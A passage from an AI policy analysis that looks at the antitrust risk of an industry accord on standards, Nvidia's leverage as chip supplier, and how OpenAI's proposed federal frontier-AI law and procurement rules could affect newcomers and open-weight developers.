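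The meetings on standards deserve closer scrutiny than the four measures. The signatories would have no Noerr-Pennington immunity for a standard they imposed privately, and a president's signature generally cannot exempt competitors from antitrust law. Nvidia is the signatory best placed to enforce such a standard because most developers, including those outside the accord, buy its chips. The accord does not call for Nvidia to refuse to sell to anyone, and Nvidia would lose sales by doing so.

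OpenAI had already described what it wanted from Congress in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The federal law it proposed in June would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and replace state rules on the same risks. It would require yearly audits of large developers and government testing of the most capable models before release. Unlike a licensing agency, the testers could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. OpenAI wrote that the rules should avoid "locking today's industry structure into law".

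One part of the plan could work against that aim. OpenAI wants federal agencies to keep frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation off government devices, and to stop buying products that rely on such models for sensitive work. A newcomer waiting for an evaluation could release its model to the public but apparently couldn't sell it to those agencies, while the largest developers already have testing agreements with the government. Open-weight developers would have another problem, because OpenAI wants evaluators to test a model together with its safeguards, which users of an open-weight model can remove.
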